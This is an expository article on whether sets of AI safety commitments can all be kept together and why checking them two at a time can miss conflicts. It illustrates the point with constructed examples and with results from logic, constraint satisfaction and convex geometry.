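# Joint consistency of AI safety commitments, and what pairwise checks miss

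## What does it mean for a set of safety commitments to be jointly satisfiable?

A set of commitments is jointly satisfiable when at least one course of action keeps all of them. The idea comes from logic and computer science, where a list of conditions is satisfiable if it has a solution, and it applies to promises with little change. AI companies make many promises about safety, including what they will test, what they will publish, and when they will hold a model back. Comparing these promises two at a time is the natural way to look for contradictions, but it misses any that arise only when three or more promises are combined.

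Here is a constructed example, with no real company behind it. A developer promises to

- publish the result of every safety evaluation it runs,
- test every new model for its ability to help someone make biological weapons, and
- publish nothing that would help someone make such weapons.

The developer has just trained a model and has not yet tested it. It can test the model and publish the result, test it and withhold the result, or skip the test. Suppose also that the result would be hazardous, because a full account of it includes the prompts that got the model to produce a working recipe.

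| | Publish every result | Test every model | Publish nothing hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and publish | kept | kept | broken |
| Test and withhold | broken | kept | kept |
| Skip the test | kept | broken | kept |

For any two columns, some row keeps both promises, but no row keeps all three. The bottom row is troubling because a developer that cared only about its two publication promises could keep both by skipping the test. Skipping it trivially keeps the promise to publish every result, since there is no result to publish.

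A commitment is a stated promise or duty that rules out some courses of action. A situation is a possible state of affairs in which commitments apply and the developer must act, such as having a new and untested model. Background facts are whatever one takes as true about the world while testing the commitments, in this case that the result is hazardous. A pairwise check tests whether the developer could keep both commitments in each pair. The three promises pass that check but still form a minimal conflict, which is a set the developer cannot keep in full but could keep if any one commitment were removed.

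### The same definitions in set notation

Write X for the set of courses of action open to the developer in a given situation, with the background facts held fixed. Each commitment corresponds to a subset of X, namely the actions that keep it. If p stands for testing and publishing, w for testing and withholding, and s for skipping the test, the example becomes

- Publish every result: K₁ = {p, s}
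- Test every model: K₂ = {p, w}
- Publish nothing hazardous: K₃ = {w, s}

Each pair of promises allows exactly one action in common: K₁ ∩ K₂ = {p}, K₁ ∩ K₃ = {s}, and K₂ ∩ K₃ = {w}. In each case, the third promise forbids exactly that action, so no action satisfies all three: K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ K₃ = ∅.

Commitments K₁, …, Kₙ are jointly satisfiable when K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ is nonempty. They pass a pairwise check when Kᵢ ∩ Kⱼ is nonempty for every i and j, which is a weaker condition when n ≥ 3. They form a minimal conflict when the full intersection is empty but removing any single Kᵢ makes it nonempty.

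Computer scientists call a minimal conflict a minimal unsatisfiable subset. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) applies the term to statements in ordinary prose and defines it slightly differently, as an inconsistent set in which every smaller subset is consistent. The two definitions agree because adding a commitment never enlarges the range of actions that satisfy all the commitments, so if removing one member makes the set consistent, removing more keeps it consistent. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) calls this property monotonicity. It also means that adding a commitment cannot resolve a conflict, and that an action satisfying the whole set satisfies every pair within it, though the whole set may still be inconsistent when every pair is consistent.

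A set can contain more than one minimal conflict. Rodler's example has five logical statements, which amount to: B is true; if B then C; C is false; if B then A; and A is false. Any two of them can hold together, but the first three form one minimal conflict, and the first, fourth and fifth form another. Both conflicts include the first statement, so dropping it resolves both.

A repair is a set of commitments whose removal or change makes the rest jointly satisfiable. Dropping B is one way to repair the constructed example. Changing a commitment is often less drastic, and the real texts closest to the example already include the needed change, an exception to the duty to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of the most capable models. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, large developers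 must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact what public safety requires, but they must describe the character of the redaction and justify it as far as the same concerns allow. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised public transparency "except insofar as doing so would increase risk". With such an exception, withholding a hazardous result no longer breaks the promise to publish, so K₁ grows to {p, w, s}, and testing and then withholding the result keeps every commitment.

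### What the background facts do

If the test result were harmless, the developer could run the test and publish the result without breaking any promise. The promises are worded the same in both cases, so a claim that some commitments conflict is incomplete without the facts it depends on.

Whether duties in a contract conflict also depends on facts outside the contract. Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, give the example of a state that must replace the rails on a line and must not hamper the transport of goods on it. The duties conflict only because replacing the rails stops the trains. A second track might remove the conflict without any change to the contract.

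Requirements engineers, who work out what a piece of software has to do, separate goals, which prescribe what a system should do, from domain properties, which describe the world it works in. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for rewrites of conflicting goals and uses this distinction to score each one for consistency. A rewrite gets 1 if its goals are consistent with the domain properties, 0.5 if the goals are consistent with each other but not with the domain properties, and 0 if the goals contradict each other. The three promises in the constructed example would get 0.5.

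The size of a conflict also depends on which statements count as facts and which as commitments. If "the result is hazardous" counts as a fourth member of the set, the minimal conflict has four members instead of three. Without that fact, the result might be harmless and the developer could publish it, and dropping any one of the promises makes one of the table's rows work. A check of every group of three would therefore find no conflict.

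Moving a promise into the background has the opposite effect. Once the developer has run the test, testing is a fixed part of the situation, and the two publication promises contradict each other on their own. Before the test, the developer could keep both publication promises by skipping it, but the testing promise rules that out.

Rodler's definitions allow for this choice by dividing the material into an analysed set and a background. A minimal conflict is a smallest group from the analysed set that cannot hold given that background. Moving B into the background of the five-statement example shrinks both conflicts from three members to two. A sensible convention is to treat whatever the developer cannot change, such as a law of nature or this year's budget, as background. Legal duties are harder to classify, because a developer can break a law but cannot repeal it. Someone who wants to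 know which voluntary promises must give way might reasonably put the law in the background too.

Situations matter for a related reason. Carvalho and colleagues use a standard example, the controller of a pump in a mine. The pump must be off when there is methane, which it might ignite, and on when the water is high. The two goals coexist peacefully until the day the mine has both methane and high water. A document that has to cover every such day needs a stricter standard than "these rules work together sometimes". Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, accordingly count two rules of equal authority as inconsistent if there is even one feasible situation in which both apply and no behaviour satisfies both. Their definition covers two rules at a time, however. For the developer with an untested model it would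 find nothing amiss in the three promises. (Duties that switch on only under some condition, like the pump's, raise further difficulties of timing and priority.)

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission leaves the agent free to act or not. Obligations and prohibitions rule something out, so they fit the definition of a commitment. A permission rules out nothing, so its set is the whole of X and it can never make an intersection empty. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) discusses this as a known gap in tests of joint compliance, which cannot detect a conflict between a rule that bans an act and another that allows it. To detect such conflicts, the legal theorist H. Hamner Hill proposed asking whether the agent could use the permission without breaking the other rules.

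### Consistency, compliance and merit

Consistency is about whether a developer *can* keep all its commitments. People easily confuse it with compliance (whether the developer does keep them) and merit (whether they were good commitments to make), and most published scorecards assess compliance or merit.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used public evidence to score 16 companies on compliance. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company received a zero when the search found no sufficient public documentation from it, so some of these scores may reflect a lack of disclosure more than broken promises.

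*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the quality of twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks. It uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores don't show whether any company's promises are consistent with each other. Xie and colleagues make a similar distinction for model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Earlier studies took the specification as given and tested whether models followed it, while Xie and colleagues looked for contradictions in the text itself.

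If a developer keeps all of its commitments in some situation, they are jointly satisfiable in that situation, because its own conduct is the course of action that the definition requires. If a situation arises in which the commitments conflict, the developer will break at least one, however good its intentions. But a developer may have contradictory commitments for years without breaking any of them if that situation never arises.

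A developer can pass a joint consistency check by promising very little. A promise to act "as appropriate" rules out almost no action in X, so it will rarely conflict with other promises. Stelling and colleagues found phrases of this sort in most frameworks, attached to decisions as weighty as pausing development, and they add that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The three constructed promises fail the check, yet many people would prefer them, with an exception for hazardous results, to a framework that passes because it is empty. Checking consistency also doesn't show whether the promises themselves are wise. In a primer on if-then commitments (promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability), the Carnegie Endowment says that the wisdom of any such commitment depends on the specifics of the risks.

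An AI developer's safety promises are usually spread over several documents. One company may have a safety framework, a model specification, pledges to several governments and statutory duties, and a conflict can involve all of them at once. Some of these promises now have legal force. California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and section 22757.15 of the same code (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. If a framework contained a true conflict, and the situation that exposes it arose, the developer would depart from its framework whatever it did. How a court would treat that is an open question, and Stelling and colleagues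 describe what counts as a violation as legally unclear.

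## How can a set of commitments fail when every pair passes?

Three commitments can be compatible in pairs even though keeping any two makes it impossible to keep the third. This can happen when a rule links two decisions that looked separate, when the commitments draw on the same resource, when there are too few options for all of them, or when the commitments form a loop.

### A linking rule

Suppose someone must wear a red shirt, must not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour. A red shirt with blue trousers satisfies the first two rules, an all-red outfit satisfies the first and third, and an all-blue outfit satisfies the last two. No outfit satisfies all three, because the first and third rules together require red trousers, which the second forbids.

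The example comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which independently designed programs act under shared rules, or norms. The researchers knew of no conflict checker that compared more than two norms at a time, so they built one called MuNoCC. It first sorts the norms into sets that share the same context, agent and action. It then rewrites every norm as a permission. The duty to wear a red shirt becomes permission to wear one, and the ban on red trousers becomes permission to wear trousers of any other colour. Finally, it tests each pair in a set, then each group of three, and so on up to the whole set. Each test checks whether there is a situation in which the agent could use all the permissions in that group at once.

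MuNoCC applies the same test to real permissions, so it can also detect conflicts that involve them, which a test of joint compliance misses. In a rescue scenario, one team's helicopters must move to areas 6, 8 and 10, another team's may move to areas 5, 7 and 9, and a further norm allows both teams to fly to the same area. No area is on both lists, so neither team can use that last permission.

Testing every group takes a lot of computation, because a set of k norms has 2ᵏ groups. In one trial with 14 norms, the largest set left after filtering had five members, and the check took about half a second. When all 14 norms shared a context, an agent and an action, the check took almost eight minutes. Filtering can therefore save a lot of time, but it assumes that norms about different actions cannot conflict. That assumption fails for the three constructed promises about testing models and publishing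 results. Testing and publishing are different actions, so the filter would put the testing promise in a set of its own, and MuNoCC would never test the three together.

Linking rules often look like the least controversial part of a policy. In another constructed example, a developer promises to run strict misuse filters on its public model, to let its security researchers use the model without those filters, and to keep the internal and public copies under the same safeguards. The promise of equal safeguards plays the same role as the matching rule. It sounds harmless, and the developer could keep it alongside either of the other promises, but not both.

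### A shared budget

Suppose a developer promises at least 40% of this year's computing power to safety research, at least 40% to existing customers and at least 40% to outside academics. Any two of these promises can be kept together because they require only 80% of the total, but all three would require 120%.

The same arithmetic applies to larger sets. If n promises each need a share s of the same resource, all n conflict but any smaller group can be kept when 1/n < s ≤ 1/(n − 1). For example, if ten promises each need 11%, any nine take 99%, but all ten would take 110%.

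The promises may leave out details that determine whether a budget conflict is real. If academics use their share for safety research, the same hour of computing might count towards two promises, so all three could fit. Buying more computers would not help with promises stated as percentages, but it could help if the developer had promised fixed amounts.

### Too few options

Suppose a developer has to run three week-long safety tests, A, B and C, before a launch two weeks away, and has enough computers to run several tests at once. It promises to run A and B in different weeks, and likewise B and C, and A and C. It can keep any two of these promises. For instance, it can keep the first two by running B in the first week and both A and C in the second. But keeping all three promises takes three weeks, which is one more than the developer has.

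He and colleagues use this idea, in the form of a graph-colouring problem, to prove that pairwise consistency does not guarantee consistency of the whole. There are N things to label, with N at least 3, and only N − 1 labels. For every pair of things, a rule says that their labels must differ, which makes N(N − 1)/2 rules. Two labels are enough to satisfy any two rules, whether or not the rules have a thing in common. But satisfying all the rules at once requires N different labels, one more than there are.

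Their theorem is about pairs, but the construction also passes checks of much larger groups of rules. Without any one rule, the two items it kept apart can share a label, and the remaining labels are just enough for the other items. The full set of rules is therefore a minimal conflict. If four tests must be scheduled over three weeks with no two in the same week, there are six rules, and any five of them can hold together. With ten tests and nine weeks there are 45 rules, and a check of every group of 44 would still find no conflict.

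### Parity round a loop

A developer might have twenty data centres arranged in a ring, each running either the old or the new version of a safety filter. For each pair of neighbours, the developer has promised either that they will run the same version or that they will run different ones. We can check whether it can keep all twenty promises by choosing a version for one centre and going round the ring. Each "same" promise keeps the version unchanged at the next centre, and each "different" promise switches it. We return to the starting version only if the number of switches is even, so the developer cannot keep all its promises if nineteen are "same" and one is "different".

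He and colleagues describe such a loop using yes-or-no variables z₁, z₂, … and fixed bits xᵢ, with xᵢ = 1 for a switch and 0 for no switch. Each claim has the form zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ ⊕ xᵢ, where ⊕ means addition with 1 + 1 = 0. A closing claim, z_{N+1} = z₁, joins the ends. The claims can all hold together exactly when x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ x_N = 0.

If the developer drops any one promise, the ring has a gap, and the developer can keep all the remaining promises by starting at one side of the gap and following them round to the other. Every impossible ring is therefore a minimal conflict. Changing any one promise from "same" to "different", or back, also changes whether the whole ring is consistent, so a reader who has seen nineteen of the twenty promises knows nothing about whether the set is consistent. With a budget, by contrast, someone who has added up most of the claims can often tell whether they will fit.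 He and colleagues point to earlier findings that transformers, the networks behind current language models, have difficulty with functions like parity, though they caution that those findings do not prove a limit on language models used as judges.

### Conflicts of any size

Checking triples as well as pairs would catch the red shirt and the 40% promises. For commitments in general, though, no fixed group size is large enough to catch every conflict.

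For any n ≥ 2, a minimal conflict of size n can consist of n − 1 promises that the developer can keep or break independently of one another, plus a commitment never to keep all of them. The developer cannot keep all n commitments, but if it drops any one, it can keep the rest. If it drops the added ban, it can keep every promise. If it drops a promise, it can break that promise to satisfy the ban and still keep the others. A check that stops at groups of size g will miss a conflict of this kind with g + 1 members.

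Nobody would write such a ban, but a deadline can have the same effect. A developer might promise to complete five audits before launch and to launch within a month. If a month is long enough for any four of the audits but not all five, the six commitments form a minimal conflict.

Checking every pair, then every triple, and so on soon becomes impractical. Thirty commitments contain 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and more than a billion groups of two or more. If one course of action keeps all thirty, it also keeps every smaller group, so a single check can be enough, but that check may be hard to carry out. For some kinds of commitment, it is enough to check groups up to a certain size. When each commitment requires the same quantity to stay within some range, for example, checking pairs is enough, which is the simplest case of Helly's theorem.

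### Rules that ask for one of three things

For some ordinary-looking rules, small checks also give no information. Such a rule might require at least one of three things, each a yes or a no on a different decision. A constructed example is "release the model's weights, or offer no hosted access, or publish a technical report". A developer breaks this rule only if it withholds the weights, offers hosted access and publishes no report. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight combinations, so the rule excludes one eighth of them, and that fraction stays the same however many other decisions the developer faces.

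Seven such rules exclude at most seven eighths of the combinations, so at least one combination always remains and a developer can follow all seven, whatever decisions they concern. Eight rules conflict if they concern the same three decisions and each excludes a different combination. Those eight rules form 246 groups of two to seven rules, and every group passes.

In logic, a rule of this form is called a clause. More generally, any set of fewer than 2ᵏ clauses of size k is satisfiable, but some sets of 2ᵏ are not. With ten options per rule, a developer could keep any 1,023 rules, but not always 1,024. *Unsatisfiable Linear CNF Formulas Are Large and Complex* (2009) also considers clauses that overlap very little, with any two sharing at most one variable. For large k, the smallest unsatisfiable sets are then much larger, growing roughly as 4ᵏ, up to factors of about k².

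Conflicts among rules scattered over many decisions are harder to spot than eight rules that exclude every combination of the same three decisions. Mathematicians have studied these scattered conflicts by drawing rules at random. Suppose there are n yes-or-no decisions. Each rule involves three of them, picked at random, and a coin toss for each decides whether a yes or a no would satisfy the rule. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of decisions, and each rule leaves seven eighths of them on average, so the expected number that satisfy all m rules is 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ. When m/n is above about 5.19, this number shrinks towards zero as n grows, and a conflict becomes almost certain.

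In fact conflicts set in earlier, because a few sets of rules with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up. Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that the change happens at a fixed ratio of rules to decisions. Below that ratio, the probability that someone can keep all the rules tends to 1 as n grows, and above it, to 0. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the change is abrupt, but left open whether the ratio at which it happens might drift as n grows. Ding, Sly and Sun (2022) proved that the threshold is fixed when the number k of options per rule is large enough, in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*. In 2026, Carenini and then OpenAI proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k ≥ 3, as Gamarnik (2026) recounts in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. One of OpenAI's internal models produced its proof.

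The exact threshold for k = 3 is unknown. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) gives a proof, formalized in the proof checker Lean, that it is at most 4.268 rules per decision. The best lower bound listed there is 3.52, and a method from statistical physics predicts a threshold of about 4.267.

A late promise can make a set of commitments impossible to keep without contradicting any single earlier one, and an idea that the OpenAI proof relies on helps to explain how. A decision is frozen if every way of keeping the existing rules settles it the same way. A new rule involves three decisions, and it makes the set impossible exactly when all three are already frozen in the way that fails the new rule. Gamarnik shows that if f of the n decisions are frozen, the chance that the next random rule does this is (f/(2n))³, in a model that allows a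 rule to pick the same decision twice. With half the decisions frozen, the chance is 1 in 64. Those decisions may have been frozen by the combined effect of many rules that each left plenty of choice, rather than by any single rule.

Molloy and Salavatipour (2006), in *The Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, describe a lemma about random rules on which most proofs in this area depend. For some constant α > 0, almost surely (with probability tending to 1 as n grows), every part of the problem that involves at most αn decisions is satisfiable. A group of αn/3 three-option rules involves at most αn decisions, so almost surely every group of that size passes. The constant α may be small, but it does not shrink as n grows. Above the threshold, then, the whole set almost surely conflicts, while the size of the smallest conflicting group grows in proportion to n.

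Computers also have trouble proving that such sets conflict. Most practical solvers use a proof method called resolution, which takes two rules such as "A or x" and "B or not x" and derives "A or B", continuing until it reaches a contradiction. Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for random rules with k ≥ 3 options, at any fixed ratio of rules to decisions, the shortest resolution proof of a conflict is almost surely exponentially long in n. Chan and Molloy note in *A Dichotomy Theorem for the Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2012) that this explains why solvers are so slow on sets just above the apparent threshold. A higher fixed ratio shortens the proofs, but they remain exponentially long.

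The random results are a reason to distrust a clean result from small checks, but we can't use them to estimate how often real policies conflict. People don't write policies at random, and a policy with a few dozen rules is far from the limit of large n.

### Three promises about a risk score

A theorem about risk scores is a less artificial example. Courts, lenders and hospitals use these scores to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, default or fall ill. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that three natural fairness conditions on a score cannot all hold except in special cases.

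Here is a constructed version. A developer scores each account from 0 to 1 for the chance that its owner is misusing the model. It has 100 accounts in the north, of which 20 are abusive, and 100 in the south, of which 10 are abusive. It promises that

- the scores are calibrated in each region, so that among northern accounts with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% are abusive, and the same goes for the south,
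- abusive accounts have the same average score in both regions, and
- honest accounts have the same average score in both regions.

Kleinberg and colleagues call the last two conditions balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. To see why the three promises conflict, let p be the share of abusive accounts in a region, y the average score of its abusive accounts and x the average score of its honest ones. Calibration makes the average score over the whole region equal to p, so

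py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) · p/(1 − p).

In the north this gives x = (1 − y)/4, and in the south x = (1 − y)/9. If both balance promises hold, x and y are the same in the two regions, so (1 − y)/4 = (1 − y)/9. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every abusive account scores 1 and every honest account scores 0. With these shares of abusive accounts, the developer can therefore keep all three promises only if it can tell the accounts apart perfectly. If the two regions had the same share, the two equations would be identical and the developer could keep all three promises without perfect accuracy.

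Whether each *pair* of promises is possible depends on how good the developer's information is. Suppose its detector flags every abusive account and also one honest account in ten. It then flags 28 accounts in the north and 19 in the south. Three ways of turning the flags into scores each keep two promises (the averages are for north and south, in that order):

| Accounts with a score above 0 | Calibrated? | Abusive average | Honest average |
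|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts, at 0.60 | no | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.06, 0.06 |
| North: 28 flagged and 10 others, at 0.53; south: 19 flagged, at 0.53 | yes | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.12, 0.05 |
| North: 28 flagged, at 0.71; south: 19 flagged and 9 others, at 0.36 | yes | 0.71, 0.36 | 0.07, 0.07 |

The calibrated options have a drawback. In the middle row, the developer mixes ten northern accounts that it knows to be honest in with the flagged ones, which lowers the whole group's score to the southern level. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that this is hard to avoid. Calibration is compatible with equalizing one kind of error, but achieving both is no better than randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions. So a developer can keep any pair of the promises, but it might not want to keep some pairs in the only way it can.

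The two balance promises are always compatible, since the developer could give every account the same score. Combining calibration with either of them requires a reasonably good detector. Mixing in unflagged accounts lowers the average score of abusive accounts towards the region's share of abusive accounts, and no calibrated score can take it below that share. Abusive accounts in the north therefore average at least 0.20, and the southern detector has to be good enough to reach that level. Honest accounts in the south can average at most 0.10, so the northern detector has to be good enough to bring its own average for honest accounts down to that level.

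With a useless detector, calibration would require a score of 0.20 for every northern account and 0.10 for every southern one. This would conflict with each balance promise separately, so a pairwise check would detect the problem. With a better detector, each pair of promises can be kept, so a pairwise check misses the conflict, which remains unless the detector is perfect.

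## When is checking pairs enough?

Checking pairs is enough when no minimal conflict can have more than two members. Whether that holds depends on the form of the commitments and the background facts. It is easiest to prove when the commitments are minimum and maximum values for quantities the developer can set independently.

### Thresholds on separate scales

In a constructed example, a developer has promised in four different documents

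- to test each model for at least four weeks, with at least three outside testers,
- to test each model for at least six weeks,
- to finish testing within eight weeks, and
- to admit at most five outside testers.

For weeks, the highest minimum is six and the lowest maximum is eight. For testers, the highest minimum is three and the lowest maximum is five. Six weeks with three testers therefore keeps all four promises.

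The general proof follows the same steps. For each scale j, let Aⱼ be the highest minimum that any commitment sets and Bⱼ the lowest maximum. If Aⱼ ≤ Bⱼ on every scale, the developer can set each quantity to its Aⱼ and keep every commitment. If Aⱼ > Bⱼ on some scale, the commitment that sets Aⱼ contradicts the one that sets Bⱼ, so a pairwise check finds the conflict. Comparing Aⱼ with Bⱼ on each scale is also faster than checking every pair.

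Geometrically, each of these commitments allows a box of plans with sides parallel to the axes. *Helly's Theorem* (Amenta, De Loera and Soberón, 2015) states the result for such boxes. If every two boxes in a finite set share a point, then there is a point common to all of them.

The proof breaks down if a trade-off links the scales. Suppose a developer can choose among three misuse filters (again a constructed example):

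| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests refused | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and strict | 97% | 6% | 0.2 seconds |
| Fast and lenient | 90% | 1% | 0.2 seconds |
| Slow | 97% | 1% | 2 seconds |

The developer promises to block at least 95% of harmful requests, to refuse at most 2% of harmless ones, and to delay answers by at most half a second. Each filter keeps two of these promises and breaks the third. Each promise sets a limit on one measure, but the developer can't choose the three numbers separately. For the same reason, the three promises of 40% of the computing power can't all be kept.

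Part of the proof still holds however the scales are linked. A plan that meets the highest minimum and the lowest maximum on each scale meets all the other thresholds too. With d scales, at most 2d commitments set those limits, so if the whole set conflicts, those commitments conflict by themselves. Amenta and colleagues credit Halman with this result for a finite list of options. A developer with fifty thresholds on three linked scales therefore needs to test only one group of at most six commitments.

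### Helly's theorem

Many commitments involve several quantities, such as a promise to spend at least twice as much on safety research as on marketing. Helly's theorem applies to these commitments if each one allows a convex set of plans, meaning a set that contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. The spending promise allows a convex set because if two budgets keep it, every weighted average of them does too. A promise to hire either no contractors or at least 50 doesn't, because hiring 25 would break it.

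By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets share one. When each commitment allows a convex set of values, d is the number of quantities the commitments concern. Checking pairs is therefore enough for one quantity, but two quantities require checking triples. For thirty such commitments about three quantities, it is enough to check the 27,405 groups of four, out of more than a billion groups of all sizes.

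Three narrow strips along the sides of a large triangle show why checking pairs is not enough in the plane. Any two strips overlap at a corner, but no point lies in all three. The same idea works in higher dimensions. For example, any three faces of a tetrahedron meet at a corner, but no point lies on all four. *Improved Helly numbers of product sets* (2024) uses this family of shapes, the simplexes, to show that d + 1 is the smallest group size that is enough to check in d dimensions.

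To see why triples *are* enough in the plane, take four convex regions, any three of which overlap. For each region i, pick a point pᵢ that lies in the other three. There are two ways to arrange four points:

- One point, say p₄, lies inside the triangle formed by the others. Those three points are all in region 4, so p₄ is too, because the region is convex. By choice, p₄ is also in regions 1, 2 and 3.
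- The points form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Say one diagonal joins p₁ and p₃, which both lie in regions 2 and 4, and the other joins p₂ and p₄, which both lie in regions 1 and 3. The crossing point is then in all four regions.

To add a fifth region, we treat the overlap of two regions as one region and repeat the argument. Radon's proof extends this to any number of dimensions.

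The Helly number of a kind of set is the smallest h such that, whenever every h sets in a finite collection have a common point, the whole collection does. It is also the size of the largest minimal conflict that sets of that kind can form. Boxes have a Helly number of 2, and convex sets in d dimensions have a Helly number of d + 1. (A limit of two on the size of minimal conflicts is also the condition under which majority votes on linked questions always give a consistent result.)

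### Whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions

A compromise between two plans may not exist when the quantities are whole numbers. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights (a) and whether to offer hosted access (b), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Consider four constructed rules:

| Rule | As an inequality | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | a + b ≥ 1 | doing neither |
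| a or not b | a ≥ b | hosted access only |
| not a or b | a ≤ b | weights only |
| not a or not b | a + b ≤ 1 | doing both |

Each rule excludes one of the four combinations, so any three rules leave one combination and all four leave none. If fractions were allowed, a = b = ½ would satisfy every rule.

Jean-Paul Doignon proved in 1973 that when commitments are convex constraints on d whole-number quantities, checking every group of 2ᵈ commitments is enough. The four rules above show that this number can't be lowered when d = 2. The eight rules from the previous section, which each excluded a different combination of three decisions, show the same for d = 3.

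A set of d yes-or-no decisions has 2ᵈ possible combinations. If the commitments together exclude all of them, we can choose, for each combination, one commitment that excludes it. The chosen commitments, at most 2ᵈ of them, already conflict. The same argument works for any list of N options, with N in place of 2ᵈ, and for commitments of any form, convex or not. So checking pairs is always enough when a developer has only two options.

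Whole numbers in general can take infinitely many values, so they need a different argument. Amenta and colleagues describe a formula for the Helly number of any set of separated points, such as the whole-number points. The Helly number equals the largest number of corners a convex shape can have if all its corners belong to the set and it contains no other point of the set. If a shape has more than 2ᵈ whole-number corners, two of them must have the same pattern of odd and even coordinates. The point halfway between those two also has whole-number coordinates, so the shape contains another point of the set. The Helly number of the whole-number points is therefore at most 2ᵈ.

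With d quantities that can take any value and k that must be whole numbers, the Helly number is (d + 1)2ᵏ. Two budgets and three yes-or-no decisions therefore require checking groups of 24. Ten yes-or-no decisions alone require groups of 1,024, and at that size it is easier to test the whole set.

Checking pairs is enough for repeating schedules measured in whole weeks. Suppose a developer promises to hold a safety review in a week when its board meets, its auditors visit, and a regulator is free, and each of these follows a fixed cycle. Two cycles can fail to ever coincide only if their lengths share a factor greater than 1, as when one always falls in odd weeks and the other in even weeks. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if every pair of cycles coincides in some week, then all of them coincide in some week. Checking pairs may not be enough if there is also a deadline. Cycles of two, three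 and five weeks that start together next coincide in pairs after 6, 10 and 15 weeks, but all three next coincide after 30. If the developer also promises to hold the review within 20 weeks, the four promises conflict, though any three are compatible.

### Pairs of commitments and pairs of variables

The four rules about weights and hosted access conflict, even though any three of them are consistent. The conflict is easy to find by following the rules' consequences. If a were "no", "a or b" would require b and "a or not b" would forbid it, so a must be "yes". By the same reasoning, the other two rules require a to be "no".

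This method works on variables (here, decisions) instead of commitments. It takes a few variables at a time, applies every rule about them, and records what follows. It can therefore find the conflict in the ring of twenty data centres, even though any nineteen of the promises are compatible. If centres 1 and 2 must run the same filter, and centres 2 and 3 must run different ones, then 1 and 3 must run different ones. This new rule replaces the two old ones, so the ring shrinks by one centre. After eighteen such steps, each involving no more than three variables, only two centres are left, with one rule that they must match and another that they must differ.

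Freuder developed a theory of these checks in *Synthesizing constraint expressions*. *On the Minimality and Global Consistency of Row-Convex Constraint Networks* (van Beek and Dechter, 1995) defines a set of rules as k-consistent if any values for k − 1 variables that satisfy the rules among them leave at least one acceptable value for any further variable. The set is strongly k-consistent if it is also j-consistent for every smaller j. If it is strongly k-consistent for k equal to the total number of variables, it is globally consistent, and one can assign values to the variables one by one without having to change an earlier choice.

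*From local to global consistency* (Dechter, 1992) proves that if each variable has at most k values and each rule involves at most r variables, strong (k(r − 1) + 1)-consistency guarantees global consistency. For yes-or-no decisions and rules that each involve two decisions, that means checking three decisions at a time.

Her proof for two-variable rules resembles the argument about N options. Suppose someone has assigned compatible values to several variables, but none of the next variable's k values works. Each of those k values must clash with some earlier choice. Picking one such choice for each value gives at most k earlier choices that together block the new variable. This contradicts strong (k + 1)-consistency, which guarantees that any k or fewer compatible choices leave a value for one more variable.

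Rules rarely have this consistency to begin with, so a program has to enforce it by adding the rules that follow from the existing ones. *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022) notes that the added rules may involve more variables, which raises r and therefore the level of consistency required. Dechter showed that yes-or-no decisions with two-variable rules avoid this problem, because their consequences are again two-variable rules. The number of steps grows at most as the cube of the number of decisions. With three or more values per variable, the problem cannot always be avoided. *Sensitive instances of the Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Barto, Kozik and colleagues, 2020) notes that no fixed level of this kind of checking can decide every graph-colouring problem with three or more colours. An example of such a problem is scheduling safety tests over three or more weeks so that certain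 tests never share a week.

Variables with many values are easier to handle when the allowed values form unbroken ranges, as they often do with dates. In a constructed example, a developer promises to start fixing problems at least three weeks after an audit begins, to launch at least three weeks after the fixing starts, and to launch within five weeks of the start of the audit. It can keep any two of these promises but not all three, because the first two together put the launch at least six weeks after the start of the audit.

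Van Beek and Dechter proved that checking three variables at a time is enough if each value of one variable leaves an unbroken range of values for any other once the program has added all the consequences. The proof reuses the argument about thresholds. Each earlier choice leaves a range for the next variable, and checking three variables at a time ensures that every two of these ranges overlap. All the ranges then share a value, because the highest minimum can't exceed the lowest maximum.

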